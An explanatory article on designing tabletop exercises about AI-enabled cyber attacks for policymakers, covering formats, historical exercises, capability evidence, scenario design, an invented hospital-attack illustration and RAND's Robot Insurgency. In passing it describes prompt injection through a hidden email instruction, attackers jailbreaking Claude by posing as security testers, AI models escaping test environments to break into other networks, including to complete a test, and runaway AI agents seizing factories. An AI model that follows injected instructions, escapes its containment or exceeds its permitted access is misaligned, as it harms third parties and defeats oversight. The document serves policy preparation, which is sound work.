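# Tabletop exercises on AI-enabled cyber threats for policymakers: design, participants and value as evidence

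## What a policy tabletop exercise on AI and cyber attacks is

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis without operating any real system. Armed forces and emergency planners have long used the method. Governments, think tanks and companies now apply it to cyber attacks that an AI system carries out or speeds up. They do so partly because few of the officials who would have to respond to such an attack have dealt with one.

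In a session, nine people might sit round a table, each playing a minister or the head of an agency. An official playing the national cyber chief tells them that intruders have been inside the control networks of two electricity companies since early morning. The intruders are moving from machine to machine faster than the companies' staff can lock them out, and an AI system seems to be carrying out most of the attack. Nobody knows who is running it. The companies could disconnect their networks, but that would cause blackouts in three cities. The prime minister, played by the person leading the session, wants a recommendation within the hour. Twenty minutes in, an aide hands round a news report that blames a foreign government.

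The scenario is the invented situation, including its date, actors and assumed technology. The news report is an inject, a new piece of information that the organisers give players during the exercise. A turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision. The facilitator leads the discussion, often while playing a role, as in this example. If the ministers disconnect the companies, someone has to decide whether that stopped the intruders and how long the power stayed off. This is called adjudication, and organisers do it with fixed rules, expert judgement or a model. Afterwards, the players step out of their roles for a debrief, and the organisers write an after-action report on what the group discussed, decided and learned.

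Some sessions need no adjudication. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the simplest kind of tabletop as one in which the emergency stays fixed while players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, prewritten messages change the situation, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. The US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), asks for a "no-fault environment". This matters a good deal when a deputy minister may have to admit not knowing who has the legal power to switch off a network.

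### Formats

Exercise formats are not named consistently. Three US Army researchers, Colbert, Kott and Knachel (2018), observed in *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* that "cyber wargame" has no settled meaning and can refer to a paper-and-pencil discussion or to an attack on systems in daily use. FEMA classes games as discussion-based exercises, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, classes them as operations-based. It is safer to classify an exercise by whether anyone plays the opponent and whether the players describe their actions or perform them.

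In a seminar discussion, the format of the session above, players say what they would do, with no opponent to respond. (US doctrine uses "seminar" alone for something closer to a lecture.) A wargame adds an opponent. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, adopts wargaming scholar Peter Perla's definition, in which the choices of players on opposing sides shape events, and events shape their later choices. Colbert and colleagues describe the usual cyber version, in which a red cell attacks, a blue cell defends, and a white cell rules on the outcomes and keeps play moving.

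In a functional exercise, staff carry out a real plan, following their actual procedures in real time as simulated events arrive, though people and equipment mostly stay where they are. In a live exercise on a test network, or cyber range, technical teams attack and defend a working imitation of real systems.

These formats suit different people. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, a planning guide by Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026), assigns discussions to political decision-makers and managers, and operational exercises to response teams, communication teams and analysts. The formats also produce different knowledge. If a minister says in a discussion that the ministry would reach the electricity company within ten minutes, that is a belief, which a functional exercise could test by having someone make the call.

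Eligible Receiver 97, an early exercise that shocked American officials, combined a tabletop game with real hacking over four days in June 1997. The game simulated attacks on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight US cities, while a team led by the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into the computers of US Pacific Command, as Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* recounts. The attackers used off-the-shelf equipment, and one of them later said that they had the defenders "on the run" by the third day. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, a study of declassified records, links the exercise directly to the creation of the Pentagon's first joint cyber command in December 1998, although a real intrusion a few months after the exercise also contributed. In the same decade, the research institute RAND ran "Day After" games in which officials worked through imagined information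 wars. In February 2010, former senior officials played the cabinet in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cyber ShockWave*, which CNN broadcast. That year ENISA also began *Cyber Europe*, a cross-border crisis exercise that it holds every two years. AI became a subject in its own right in 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first US public-private exercise on AI security incidents.

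### Four purposes

Organisers may want to train people, test a plan, explore an unfamiliar problem or persuade an audience. Many exercises combine several of these aims, which call for conflicting design choices.

Somebody has to know the right response before an exercise can teach it. Murphy points out that a training game has to get cause and effect roughly right, because players will apply its lessons in real life. Few responses to AI-enabled attacks are known to be right yet, so a training session can end up teaching the organisers' guesses. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, warns that players in open role-play may learn wrong lessons that the game strongly reinforces. She recommends follow-up work to correct them.

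To test a plan, organisers need the plan, the people who would carry it out, and evaluators who compare those people's actions with what the plan requires. Under US doctrine, controllers work from a master list of events to keep players within set bounds. Those bounds make sense in a test but are harmful in an exploratory exercise, where the most useful moment may come when a player does something the organisers never considered. Exploration also belongs earlier, when there is usually no plan to test. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to hold games early, while the nature of the problem is still unclear.

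Sponsors can mistake the result of an exploratory exercise for a finding. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) write in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that people often confuse games that explore a problem with games that collect data to answer a question. A single session with no comparison group produces one possible future and no measure of how likely it is.

Some exercises are meant to persuade, which is the purpose organisers are least likely to put in the title. The organisers of Cyber ShockWave were fairly open about it. Dark Reading's *Cyberattack Drill Shows U.S. Unprepared* described the event as an effort to make US officials take cybersecurity more seriously, and reported its finding that the country was ill-prepared. That aim weakens the finding, because organisers who want to alarm an audience will pick an attack large enough to overwhelm the players, and the players'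 failure then reflects that choice as much as any weakness in government. The event's supporters included Symantec and a division of General Dynamics, both of which sold security products or services. The warning may still have been true, but viewers could not tell how much of the failure was due to the state of American defences and how much to the severity of the script. Goldblum and Reddie raise a related worry that, in the worst case, adjudicators can steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants.

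Even a vivid and accurate game does not always persuade. Dougherty recalls in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several pandemic exercises before COVID-19 anticipated both the course of events and the policy obstacles very precisely, but did not prompt preparation or guide the response.

### The stages of an attack, and what AI changes

A cyber operation has several stages, and defenders have some chance of noticing it at each. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber services, lists seven stages. The attackers study the target from outside. They get into one machine and make sure they can return to it. They collect passwords, gain an administrator's powers and spread to other machines. Finally, they achieve their objective, typically control of the whole network, which lets them steal files or shut systems down. Human operators spend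 hours or days on this work, and some stages delay all the others, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

At the first stage, AI mostly adds scale. A human team has to choose whom to study, but Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Attack* that one person can direct hundreds or thousands of AI agents (systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) at different targets at the same time. At the point of entry, the larger change is that attackers need less skill. Unskilled attackers used to depend on tools written by better programmers, but an agent can now write such tools on request. Once inside, attackers gain speed. Each step depends on what the last one found, so a person has to stop, read and decide what to do next. An agent can repeat this process by itself, day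 and night.

The last stage is less certain. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber attacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, had to work through complex secrecy rules, and lacked enough experts. He expects AI to help attackers mainly by easing the shortage of experts. A scenario that goes straight from a network intrusion to a month-long national blackout therefore assumes that the attackers have also found a way to predict the effects, and players can reasonably ask how.

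Two real cases show the range of attackers who use AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic's model, Claude, did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human guidance and compressed months of skilled labour into days. That group was already capable. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker with little skill. Researchers at the firm OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of this person's sessions with AI agents from a compromised server. They found that many of the instructions were vague and that the agent had filled in the gaps.

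Of the three changes, the change in skill may be the most difficult for players. Part of their task is attribution, which means judging who is responsible and deciding whether to say so publicly. A sophisticated intrusion used to suggest that a state or a well-funded gang was responsible, but it is weaker evidence of that once a single unskilled person can carry one out.

The attacks described so far are carried out with AI. Exercises often mix these with attacks on AI systems, a separate problem in which the target is a model or a product built on one. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email so that a company's AI assistant reads it, follows it and sends out confidential files. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The two kinds of attack also require different people to respond. If AI helps someone break into a power company, the company's defenders, the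 police and the intelligence services have the main roles, whereas if someone subverts a widely used model, its developer and every business that relies on it have to act. When a scenario switches between the two without warning, players can end up arguing over who should respond.

Some real events cross the line between the two categories. The group in the 2025 case got past Claude's safeguards by passing its work off as legitimate security testing, then used the model to attack other targets. In July 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network by itself, which fits neither category. Designers can reasonably include such cases, provided they do so on purpose.

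### The position in late 2026

Two RAND studies that appeared four weeks apart show how quickly a scenario's assumptions can become outdated. The earlier one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a series of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had access to leading AI models of 2025. The models made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three complete attack sequences, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. The models also refused requests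 from half of the participants who had access to them.

RAND published that result on 28 May 2026. On 25 June it published Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), in which the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that acts directly on a computer, running models available in April. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Running all the challenges cost less than 20 US dollars in total.

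| | Trial with people | Retest with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 participants, half with AI models to consult | Claude Code, with minimal human oversight |
| AI models | Leading models of 2025 | Models available in April 2026 |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under one hour per challenge |

The comparison is striking but loose, because both the models and the way of using them had changed, and nobody can say how much each contributed. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts themselves and kept them free of any meaningful cyber knowledge, which is not quite the same as watching novices try. The OALABS case partly fills that gap because it involved a real attacker. A larger limitation, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody was defending the target systems. Real organisations have staff, also equipped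 with AI tools, who may notice an intruder and respond.

Later tests have used harder targets. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest practice network, a simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public might not get the same performance. Safeguards are a weaker barrier in open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone can alter such a model and its developer cannot withdraw it. AISI has found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six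 to ten months.

Officials had reached a similar view by the summer. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged leaders to test their response plans and to assume that breaches will occur. The warning carries weight because of who signed it, but it adds little evidence. Although several of the agencies belong to intelligence services, the signatories did not cite secret sources for their timeline, as CyberScoop noted in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was writing about AI's offensive capability in the present tense, in *A major step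 change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The allied agencies also cautioned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is about as long as it takes to plan an exercise. Zacharis and colleagues give the planning time for a tabletop as four to eight weeks in one part of their guide and at least six months in another. Their formula for larger events starts from six months and adds time for length, complexity and the number of outside groups, which gives about 23 months for a two-day national exercise. Planners who followed it for an exercise in December 2026 would have started in January 2025, eight months before the first of RAND's volunteers used a chatbot. Organisers can reduce the risk of using an outdated scenario by recording and dating its assumptions about what AI can do, then checking them again shortly before the exercise.

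## How designers turn a policy question into a scenario and rules

Designers choose the scenario's assumptions about AI relatively late. Organisers who start with a striking attack can usually give ministers something to discuss, but the discussion may not help with any decision the government has to make. It is safer for designers to start with the policy question, then settle which decision would reveal the answer, who makes it and what that person would know at the time. They can then base the injects, the rules for consequences and the notetaker's instructions on those choices.

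### From question to record

Games help when nobody yet understands which factors matter in a policy problem or how they affect one another, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on crisis exercises about advanced AI. The report takes this point from Edward Parson's 1996 essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* Games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, as War on the Rocks points out. For the same reason, ministers in an exercise cannot establish whether an AI agent could get into a particular power station; that is a question for technical tests. Suitable questions for a tabletop therefore concern choices, legal powers and missing preparations.

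One source of such questions is *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a framework by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), also from RAND. They accept that nobody knows when AI-enabled attacks will happen or exactly what they will be able to do, and offer questions to guide government decisions in seven policy areas. Organisers can use the areas as a checklist because they correspond to things governments can do. The table pairs each area with an invented question and a decision that would help to answer it.

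| Policy area | Question for an exercise | Decision that would reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector engagement | What should a government arrange with AI developers before an attack? | Whether to have a developer suspend accounts that defenders may also be using |
| Diplomacy | When would a government share unconfirmed evidence with a rival? | Whether to call the rival's leader before the intelligence services agree on a culprit |
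| Law enforcement | Can police act quickly enough against rented servers abroad? | Whether to wait for a foreign court or approach the hosting company directly |
| Finance | When would officials stop payments in order to protect them? | Whether to close a payment system for a day |
| Commerce | Who should be able to rent large amounts of computing power? | Whether to order cloud companies to cut off unverified customers |
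| Military | What evidence would justify striking back? | Whether to disable the attackers' servers in a neutral country |
| Intelligence | How much would the services reveal to help companies defend themselves? | Whether to publish a warning that could expose a source |

Requiring a specific decision matters because players can answer a general question without committing themselves. For example, ministers asked about relations with AI developers will probably agree that they should be closer. Having to get an account suspended by three o'clock may show them that nobody has the company's phone number.

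In a 1973 paper, Peter deLeon of RAND described two ways to make players act, according to A Horse of Peas' *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a page of blog posts on policy games. Designers can open in the middle of a crisis, so that players have to respond, or open earlier and have the organisers apply pressure if players are too cautious. A two-hour session leaves little time for the slower opening, but the faster one gives players no chance to prevent the crisis. DeLeon also warned against handing players a menu of options, because designers can unconsciously make some options more attractive than others, and players may stop inventing their own. Designers can reduce these risks by asking for players' ideas before showing them the menu.

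Designers next need to find out who would make the decision in real life. If only a company's chief executive can disconnect its network, a table of ministers will spend the session exercising a power they do not have. Players can learn something useful from discovering this, but the organisers should know it beforehand and give the company a seat. Senior players also limit how long the session can be. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, observes that most civilian leaders in US national security rarely or never take part in high-level simulations, because their in-boxes are always full. The exercises that Smith and colleagues describe last two hours and need no preparation from players.

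Designers then have to work out what each player would know, which is difficult for people who already know the ending. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it cannot tell how hard the face is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. Designers can test a draft briefing in the same way, by asking a colleague from another department to read it and say what seems to be going on.

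Injects supply the rest of the information. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 academic papers. Of the eight that described an exercise's format in enough detail to classify, seven used a series of injects that the players had not seen beforehand. The reviewers note that organisers deliberately overload players with messages to imitate the stress of an emergency. That may suit an incident response team, but in a short policy session every extra message takes time away from the decision. Organisers can leave out any inject that would not change what a player might choose.

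If the players' choices are to have consequences, organisers also have to choose a method of adjudication, such as expert judgement or fixed rules. Experts can respond to an option nobody foresaw, which fixed rules cannot cover. But fixed rules are harder to bend towards a favoured result and make it easier to compare groups.

Finally, organisers should decide before the session what to record, because no notetaker can catch everything. In RAND's exercises on advanced AI, notetakers listen for the issues on which players' judgements depend, the capabilities players wish they had, and the plans they think somebody should have written. They also note needs that the discussion only implies. Because these are the notetaker's interpretation, it helps to keep them separate from what players said. Vykopal and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which observers score trainees on qualities such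 as timeliness and accuracy. This requires organisers to define good performance in advance, which they can do for an established procedure but rarely for a new kind of attack.

### The Day After method

RAND's Day After method combines most of these steps in a format that organisers can reuse. RAND first used it after the Soviet Union broke up, to learn how people who help make US defence policy would respond to new nuclear powers. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, explain why they chose an exercise. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and a survey would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. The team also rejected a game with two opposing sides. Each game might have developed differently, making the groups hard to compare, and running it would have distracted the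 researchers from watching the players.

In one format, groups of 6 to 12 people advise the president in three steps. The first is set on "the day of" a crisis, such as a country threatening to use a nuclear weapon. The second moves to "the day after", when someone has used one. The third returns to "the day before", months or years earlier, and the group considers which policies might have prevented the crisis or reduced the damage. More than 200 people took part across four scenarios.

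RAND adapted the method to cyber attacks in 1995, as Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) recount in *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the scenario, Iran and an allied movement inside Saudi Arabia attacked the computer systems of the Saudi and US governments during a military crisis in the Gulf. At each step, the players revised a draft memo to the president and agreed on recommendations where they could. Their options in the first step included limiting air traffic, rationing electricity and closing the banks. The exercise took about four hours. Several groups usually worked through it at the same time and compared their answers after each step.

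The organisers wrote the second crisis beforehand and handed it out only on the day, so players could not read ahead. Every group faced the same situation whatever it had chosen in the first step. That made the groups comparable, but nobody could see whether a first response would have worked. The draft memo saved time and gave each group the same issues to settle, but it also fixed many of the options in advance.

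The third step, which most crisis exercises lack, turns a discussion of the emergency into a list of things to do. Molander and colleagues put it last so that players would draw up the list while the problems were still fresh. Groups could reach contradictory conclusions. In June 1995, seven groups considered whether the United States needed a protected minimum set of information systems to keep the country functioning. One group thought the idea neither feasible nor affordable, while another thought it necessary and wanted the Pentagon to run it. Such a result shows policymakers where to expect disagreement, though it does not settle it. In 1993, Millot and colleagues, who had picked their participants deliberately, likewise claimed only to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, and nothing of statistical relevance.

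In a 1964 debate among RAND researchers, Robert Levine argued that playing through a plausible event can make it seem probable, while events that nobody has played seem less real. The 1995 exercises may have had this effect. According to the summary brief *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), players took the dangers more seriously the more they learned and debated. They may have been learning about a real problem, but the designers acknowledged that they had put the most severe threats they came across into one concentrated period, which may also have influenced the players.

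Since then the method has become shorter, and the third step has been cut the most. Smith and colleagues use 10 to 16 players and two turns, and refer readers to chapter 12 of RAND's *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* (2003) for a fuller account of the method. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their earlier decisions, but only some sessions also cover what people could have done before the crisis. Organisers who are short of time might do better to cut an inject than this return to the present, which produces the part of the record that a ministry can act on.

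The same format can serve different sponsors. In *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (1996), Anderson and Hearn used it with about 60 participants to consider which security research the Pentagon's research agency should fund. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

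### Choosing the scenario

RAND's designers considered four scenarios for the 1995 exercise: a Gulf crisis, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian crime syndicate smuggling nuclear material, and an uprising in Mexico. They soon narrowed the choice to the first two. A Chinese attack would have brought a large nuclear threat into every discussion and tempted players to talk about American cyber attacks, which the Pentagon had asked RAND to avoid as far as possible. The Gulf was familiar to the players and covered more of the issues the sponsor cared about. RAND could also reuse a structure it had already tested in exercises on nuclear proliferation. The designers wanted a plausible story, but they mainly compared how well each scenario suited the question, the players and the time available.

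Another RAND author, H. A. DeWeerd, objected to building a scenario backwards from a problem. He thought designers should first describe where current trends lead, then look for the crises most likely to follow. *A Horse of Peas* replies that sponsors nearly always arrive with a problem in mind, so designers have to fill in the background afterwards. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, took a middle course for a workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. They started from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. From these they built five scenarios for 2030, chosen to expose neglected risks rather than to predict. Such scenarios help a government decide what to worry about, but a session on one decision still needs a particular attacker, target and date.

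Varying several features of a scenario at once makes the results hard to interpret. The Republic of Agora (2025) republished a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in which players faced a massive cyber attack by Russia, China or Iran. The scenarios also differed in the scale of destruction, the international context and the certainty of attribution. This design covers many situations, but if players respond more harshly to one attack than another, nobody can tell whether the reason is the country, the damage or the quality of the evidence. Organisers who want to identify the reason should change only one feature between scenarios.

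The choice of attacker affects which responses players consider. Criminals bring in the police and familiar laws, but the session can turn into an ordinary argument about paying ransoms. A hostile state brings in the armed forces and allies, but players may fall back on what they already think about that state. Molander and colleagues noticed that their players responded most easily to whatever they knew best. If an AI system acts without anyone's direction, players lose the usual options of deterring, prosecuting or negotiating with its operator. Some will also want to spend time arguing about whether this could happen, and a real case helps with that. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to complete the test. A scenario close to that event, with an AI system pursuing a narrow task by harmful means,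 would require players to accept much less than RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which AI agents seize factories around the world.

Designers have to decide whether the attackers use a closed or an open-weight AI model. If the model is closed, its developer can inspect the attackers' accounts and cut them off. This gives players something to do and makes the company an important participant, though the discussion may end as soon as someone suggests contacting it. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut attackers off, so players have to concentrate on defence, hosting companies and recovery. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by well under a year, so a scenario set a year ahead can plausibly give attackers either kind. Designers can also make an AI product the target. Participants in CISA's 2024 exercise told Axios that responding to such an attack would require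 a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

Designers have to decide when players learn who the attacker is. Naming the attacker at the start leaves more time for the response, but it removes one of the hardest parts of a real crisis, which is working out who is responsible. Leaving the attacker unknown can use up the session, because players can always ask for more evidence. Many designers will want to reveal the culprit in the second turn, as RAND did in Robot Insurgency. Until then they have to keep the secret, which the scenario's title or even the invitation can give away. Players invited to an exercise about advanced AI have reason to suspect an AI system, regardless of the intelligence they receive during the game.

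Setting a scenario in the near future keeps today's laws, institutions and weaknesses in place, so players cannot assume that the weaknesses have been fixed. Smith and colleagues set their exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and told players that vulnerabilities would be comparable to existing ones. This can favour the attackers, who receive new AI while the defenders stay much as they are, so designers should also specify what AI the defenders have. A more distant date gives players room to imagine new institutions, but it requires more speculation and leads to fewer decisions that they could take now.

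Designers also decide how capable to make the attacker's AI. If the attacker is weak, players may think that existing procedures are good enough. A US Army exercise reported by Breaking Defense, set in 2027, instead gave the adversary an AI that adapted its attacks arguably faster than a human defender could follow. An extreme assumption like this can show where a plan fails, but if the attacker is too strong, no choice the players make affects the outcome. Many players in Robot Insurgency concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI agents had already spread so widely. A government can learn from this that it should prepare earlier, but it learns little about which response is better.

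DeWeerd accepted that designers must sometimes give up credibility to reach the question they care about, and advised them to tell players where they have done so. In an exercise on AI, designers can do this with a one-page sheet that lists what the attackers' system can do, what it cannot do and the evidence for each assumption. The limits are as important as the abilities, because without them a player can defeat any proposal by saying that the AI would get round it.

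A scenario can also be written in a way that leads players to a particular answer. Suppose a ministry wants a new emergency power over cloud companies. If designers write a briefing in which the government lacks the power and every other option fails, and the players then recommend the power, their recommendation only repeats the briefing. Organisers can check for this by asking an opponent of the policy to read the draft and by running a trial session. If nobody in the trial defends an option, either the option is bad or the designers have made it look bad.

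### Guidance and planning time

Official guides help more with organising an exercise than with choosing its scenario. Vykopal and colleagues list standards and guides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), FEMA, ENISA and the International Organization for Standardization, but they found no prevailing way of preparing exercises in the 14 papers they reviewed. One exercise followed NIST's guidance and another followed ENISA's. The U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) covers planning, preparation, running the game and reporting. It describes wargaming as more art than science and warns readers not to let its procedures limit their creativity. OpAnalytics' guide to seminar wargames recommends a small study team that meets often, with occasional workshops for a wider group.

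RAND's 1995 project shows how a team can work faster than the longer official timetables. In January, the Pentagon set up the board that RAND was supporting. RAND tried the exercise on its own staff in Washington on 9 February and in California two weeks later. Outside experts played in March, followed by officials and executives of increasing seniority, and four-star officers took part on 13 May. The designers revised the exercise throughout, and less senior players, whose time was easier to get, found many of its faults before the most senior ones arrived. RAND could work this quickly because it reused a tested structure from the nuclear exercises. A government could do something similar by keeping one format and replacing only the scenario and the sheet of AI assumptions.

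### An illustration: two hours for a mid-sized country

The following exercise is an invented illustration. The country has ten million people and no frontier AI company. Its government wants to know what to arrange with foreign AI developers, hosting companies and other governments before an AI-enabled attack. The session takes place in early 2027, and the scenario is set six months later.

Eight players take the roles of the ministers for health, the interior, digital affairs, foreign affairs and justice, the heads of the cyber agency and the intelligence service, and the chief executive of a company that runs patient records for 40 hospitals. The facilitator plays the cabinet secretary. Each player has a card with private information. The first ten minutes cover the rules and the sheet of AI assumptions.

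| Time and inject | What particular roles know | Decision it forces | What the notetaker records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0:10, turn 1.** The cyber agency reports intruders in the records company. They reached six hospitals overnight, at a pace that suggests an AI agent. | Health: hospitals can work safely on paper for 36 hours. Company: reconnecting them takes 48 hours. | Disconnect all 40 hospitals, only the six, or none | The choice, who claims the authority to make it, and whether anyone puts the two times together |
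| **0:25.** A foreign AI developer emails the government's general enquiries address. It offers to suspend 200 suspicious accounts. | Cyber agency: the hospitals' security contractor uses the same model and may be among the 200. Digital: the government has no agreement or named contact with the developer. | Accept, ask for details of the accounts first, or refuse | Who would reply, under what legal power, and how long players think it would take |
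| **0:40.** A newspaper blames a neighbouring state. | Intelligence: the evidence fits that state and a criminal gang about equally well. Foreign: the neighbour's ambassador wants a meeting today. | What to say in public and to the ambassador | The agreed wording, and whether the accusation changes anyone's view on disconnecting |
| **0:55, turn 2, two days later.** Attackers have locked records at more hospitals. They now use an open-weight model on rented servers in three countries. | Cyber agency: no developer can withdraw this model. Justice: one of the three countries has no legal assistance treaty. | Approach the hosting companies, go through the courts, or disable the servers without permission | Options that players suggest before they see this list, and objections to each |
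| **1:15.** A ransom note gives the company six hours to pay. | Interior: the wording matches an earlier gang's notes, which are available online. Company: its insurer is willing to pay. | Forbid the payment, allow it, or leave it to the company | Whether players treat the note as proof that criminals are responsible |
| **1:35, the day before.** The facilitator returns to the present, and players show one another their cards. | Everyone now knows everything. | Choose three preparations, each with an owner and a deadline | The three choices, the rejected proposals, and who disagreed |

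The organisers write the rules for consequences on a card before the session. If the players disconnected all 40 hospitals, the attackers have locked the records of eight by the second turn, but every hospital has worked on paper for longer than is safe. If they disconnected only the six, the number is 15, and if they disconnected none, it is 24. Accepting the developer's offer reduces the number by three, but the security contractor loses its tools as well. The figures are meant to give every choice a drawback and to stop the facilitator from improvising one, and they are not evidence about real hospitals.

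Under the sheet of assumptions, the attackers' agent can move through a company's network without a person directing each step. AISI's tests make this reasonable, although they took place on practice networks. The agent cannot reach machines that are offline, and it makes mistakes that alert defenders can see. The contractor has a comparable agent for defence, which makes suspending the accounts a dilemma.

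Changing the model between turns keeps players from settling on one easy answer. In the first turn, they learn how useful a working relationship with a developer would be. In the second, that relationship no longer helps, and they need hosting companies and foreign courts. A government that played only one turn might conclude, depending on which, that it just needs a contact at the developer or that developers do not matter.

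The missing agreement with the developer appears only on the digital minister's card. If the opening briefing mentioned it, the players would know from the start what the organisers wanted them to recommend. But the players may never ask about it. Vykopal and colleagues cite research on facilitators' errors of commission and omission. Here, the facilitator could give away the answer by prompting the minister too early, or leave the group planning around an agreement that does not exist by never mentioning the gap. In this design the facilitator waits until the group has decided, then asks the digital minister to read out the card, and the notetaker records that no one had asked.

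In the final 25 minutes, the facilitator should also ask which of the three preparations would still help if the target were a port, or if the neighbouring state turned out to be responsible. A preparation that would help no matter who was behind the attack is a no-regret option. Asking this question also makes the government less likely to spend its money preparing only for the attack its ministers rehearsed.

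## Crisis discussions with senior officials

In RAND's exercise Robot Insurgency, American players looked for no-regret options in a far larger crisis. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each group played the Principals Committee, in which US cabinet members and agency heads agree on national security advice for the president. Smith and colleagues published the results on 22 October 2025. RAND followed with Cyber Surprise in March 2026, on a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations. In July 2026 RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, reported on sessions in which German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals using a model that the officials' own government had paid for.

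### Robot Insurgency

The first turn opens after a cyber attack on physical systems, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options against suspected states. A week later, in the second turn, players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

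A subject expert briefed the players at the start of each turn and answered their questions. The facilitator, playing the national security adviser, then led them through objectives, options and likely consequences. A notetaker recorded the discussion, and RAND analysts who had watched the sessions later went through the notes to identify the judgements that players' decisions depended on. Smith and colleagues arrange the results by the issues players argued about and do not list what each group advised the president, so readers cannot tell, for instance, how many of the four groups wanted to mobilise forces against China.

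In every run, players discussed who was behind the attack, and the answer determined almost everything else they wanted to do. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had escaped control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

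A government would find it very hard to do all of this at once. American warships heading for the Taiwan Strait would give Beijing a good reason to refuse a request to shut down Chinese networks, and perhaps to see the request as part of an attack. Working closely with Beijing would also be dangerous, because it would show a possible attacker which American systems were failing. A group that wrongly guessed China was responsible and mobilised against it in the first turn would need its cooperation in the second.

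Players looked for ways to avoid choosing between confronting China and cooperating with it. They asked for options that would deter other states from exploiting the emergency, and in all four runs they thought a back channel to Beijing about runaway AI would help if the two governments set it up beforehand. A government with both might be able to warn China against opportunism while still asking for its help. Neither existed in the exercise, so the choice may be less absolute than it seemed to the players.

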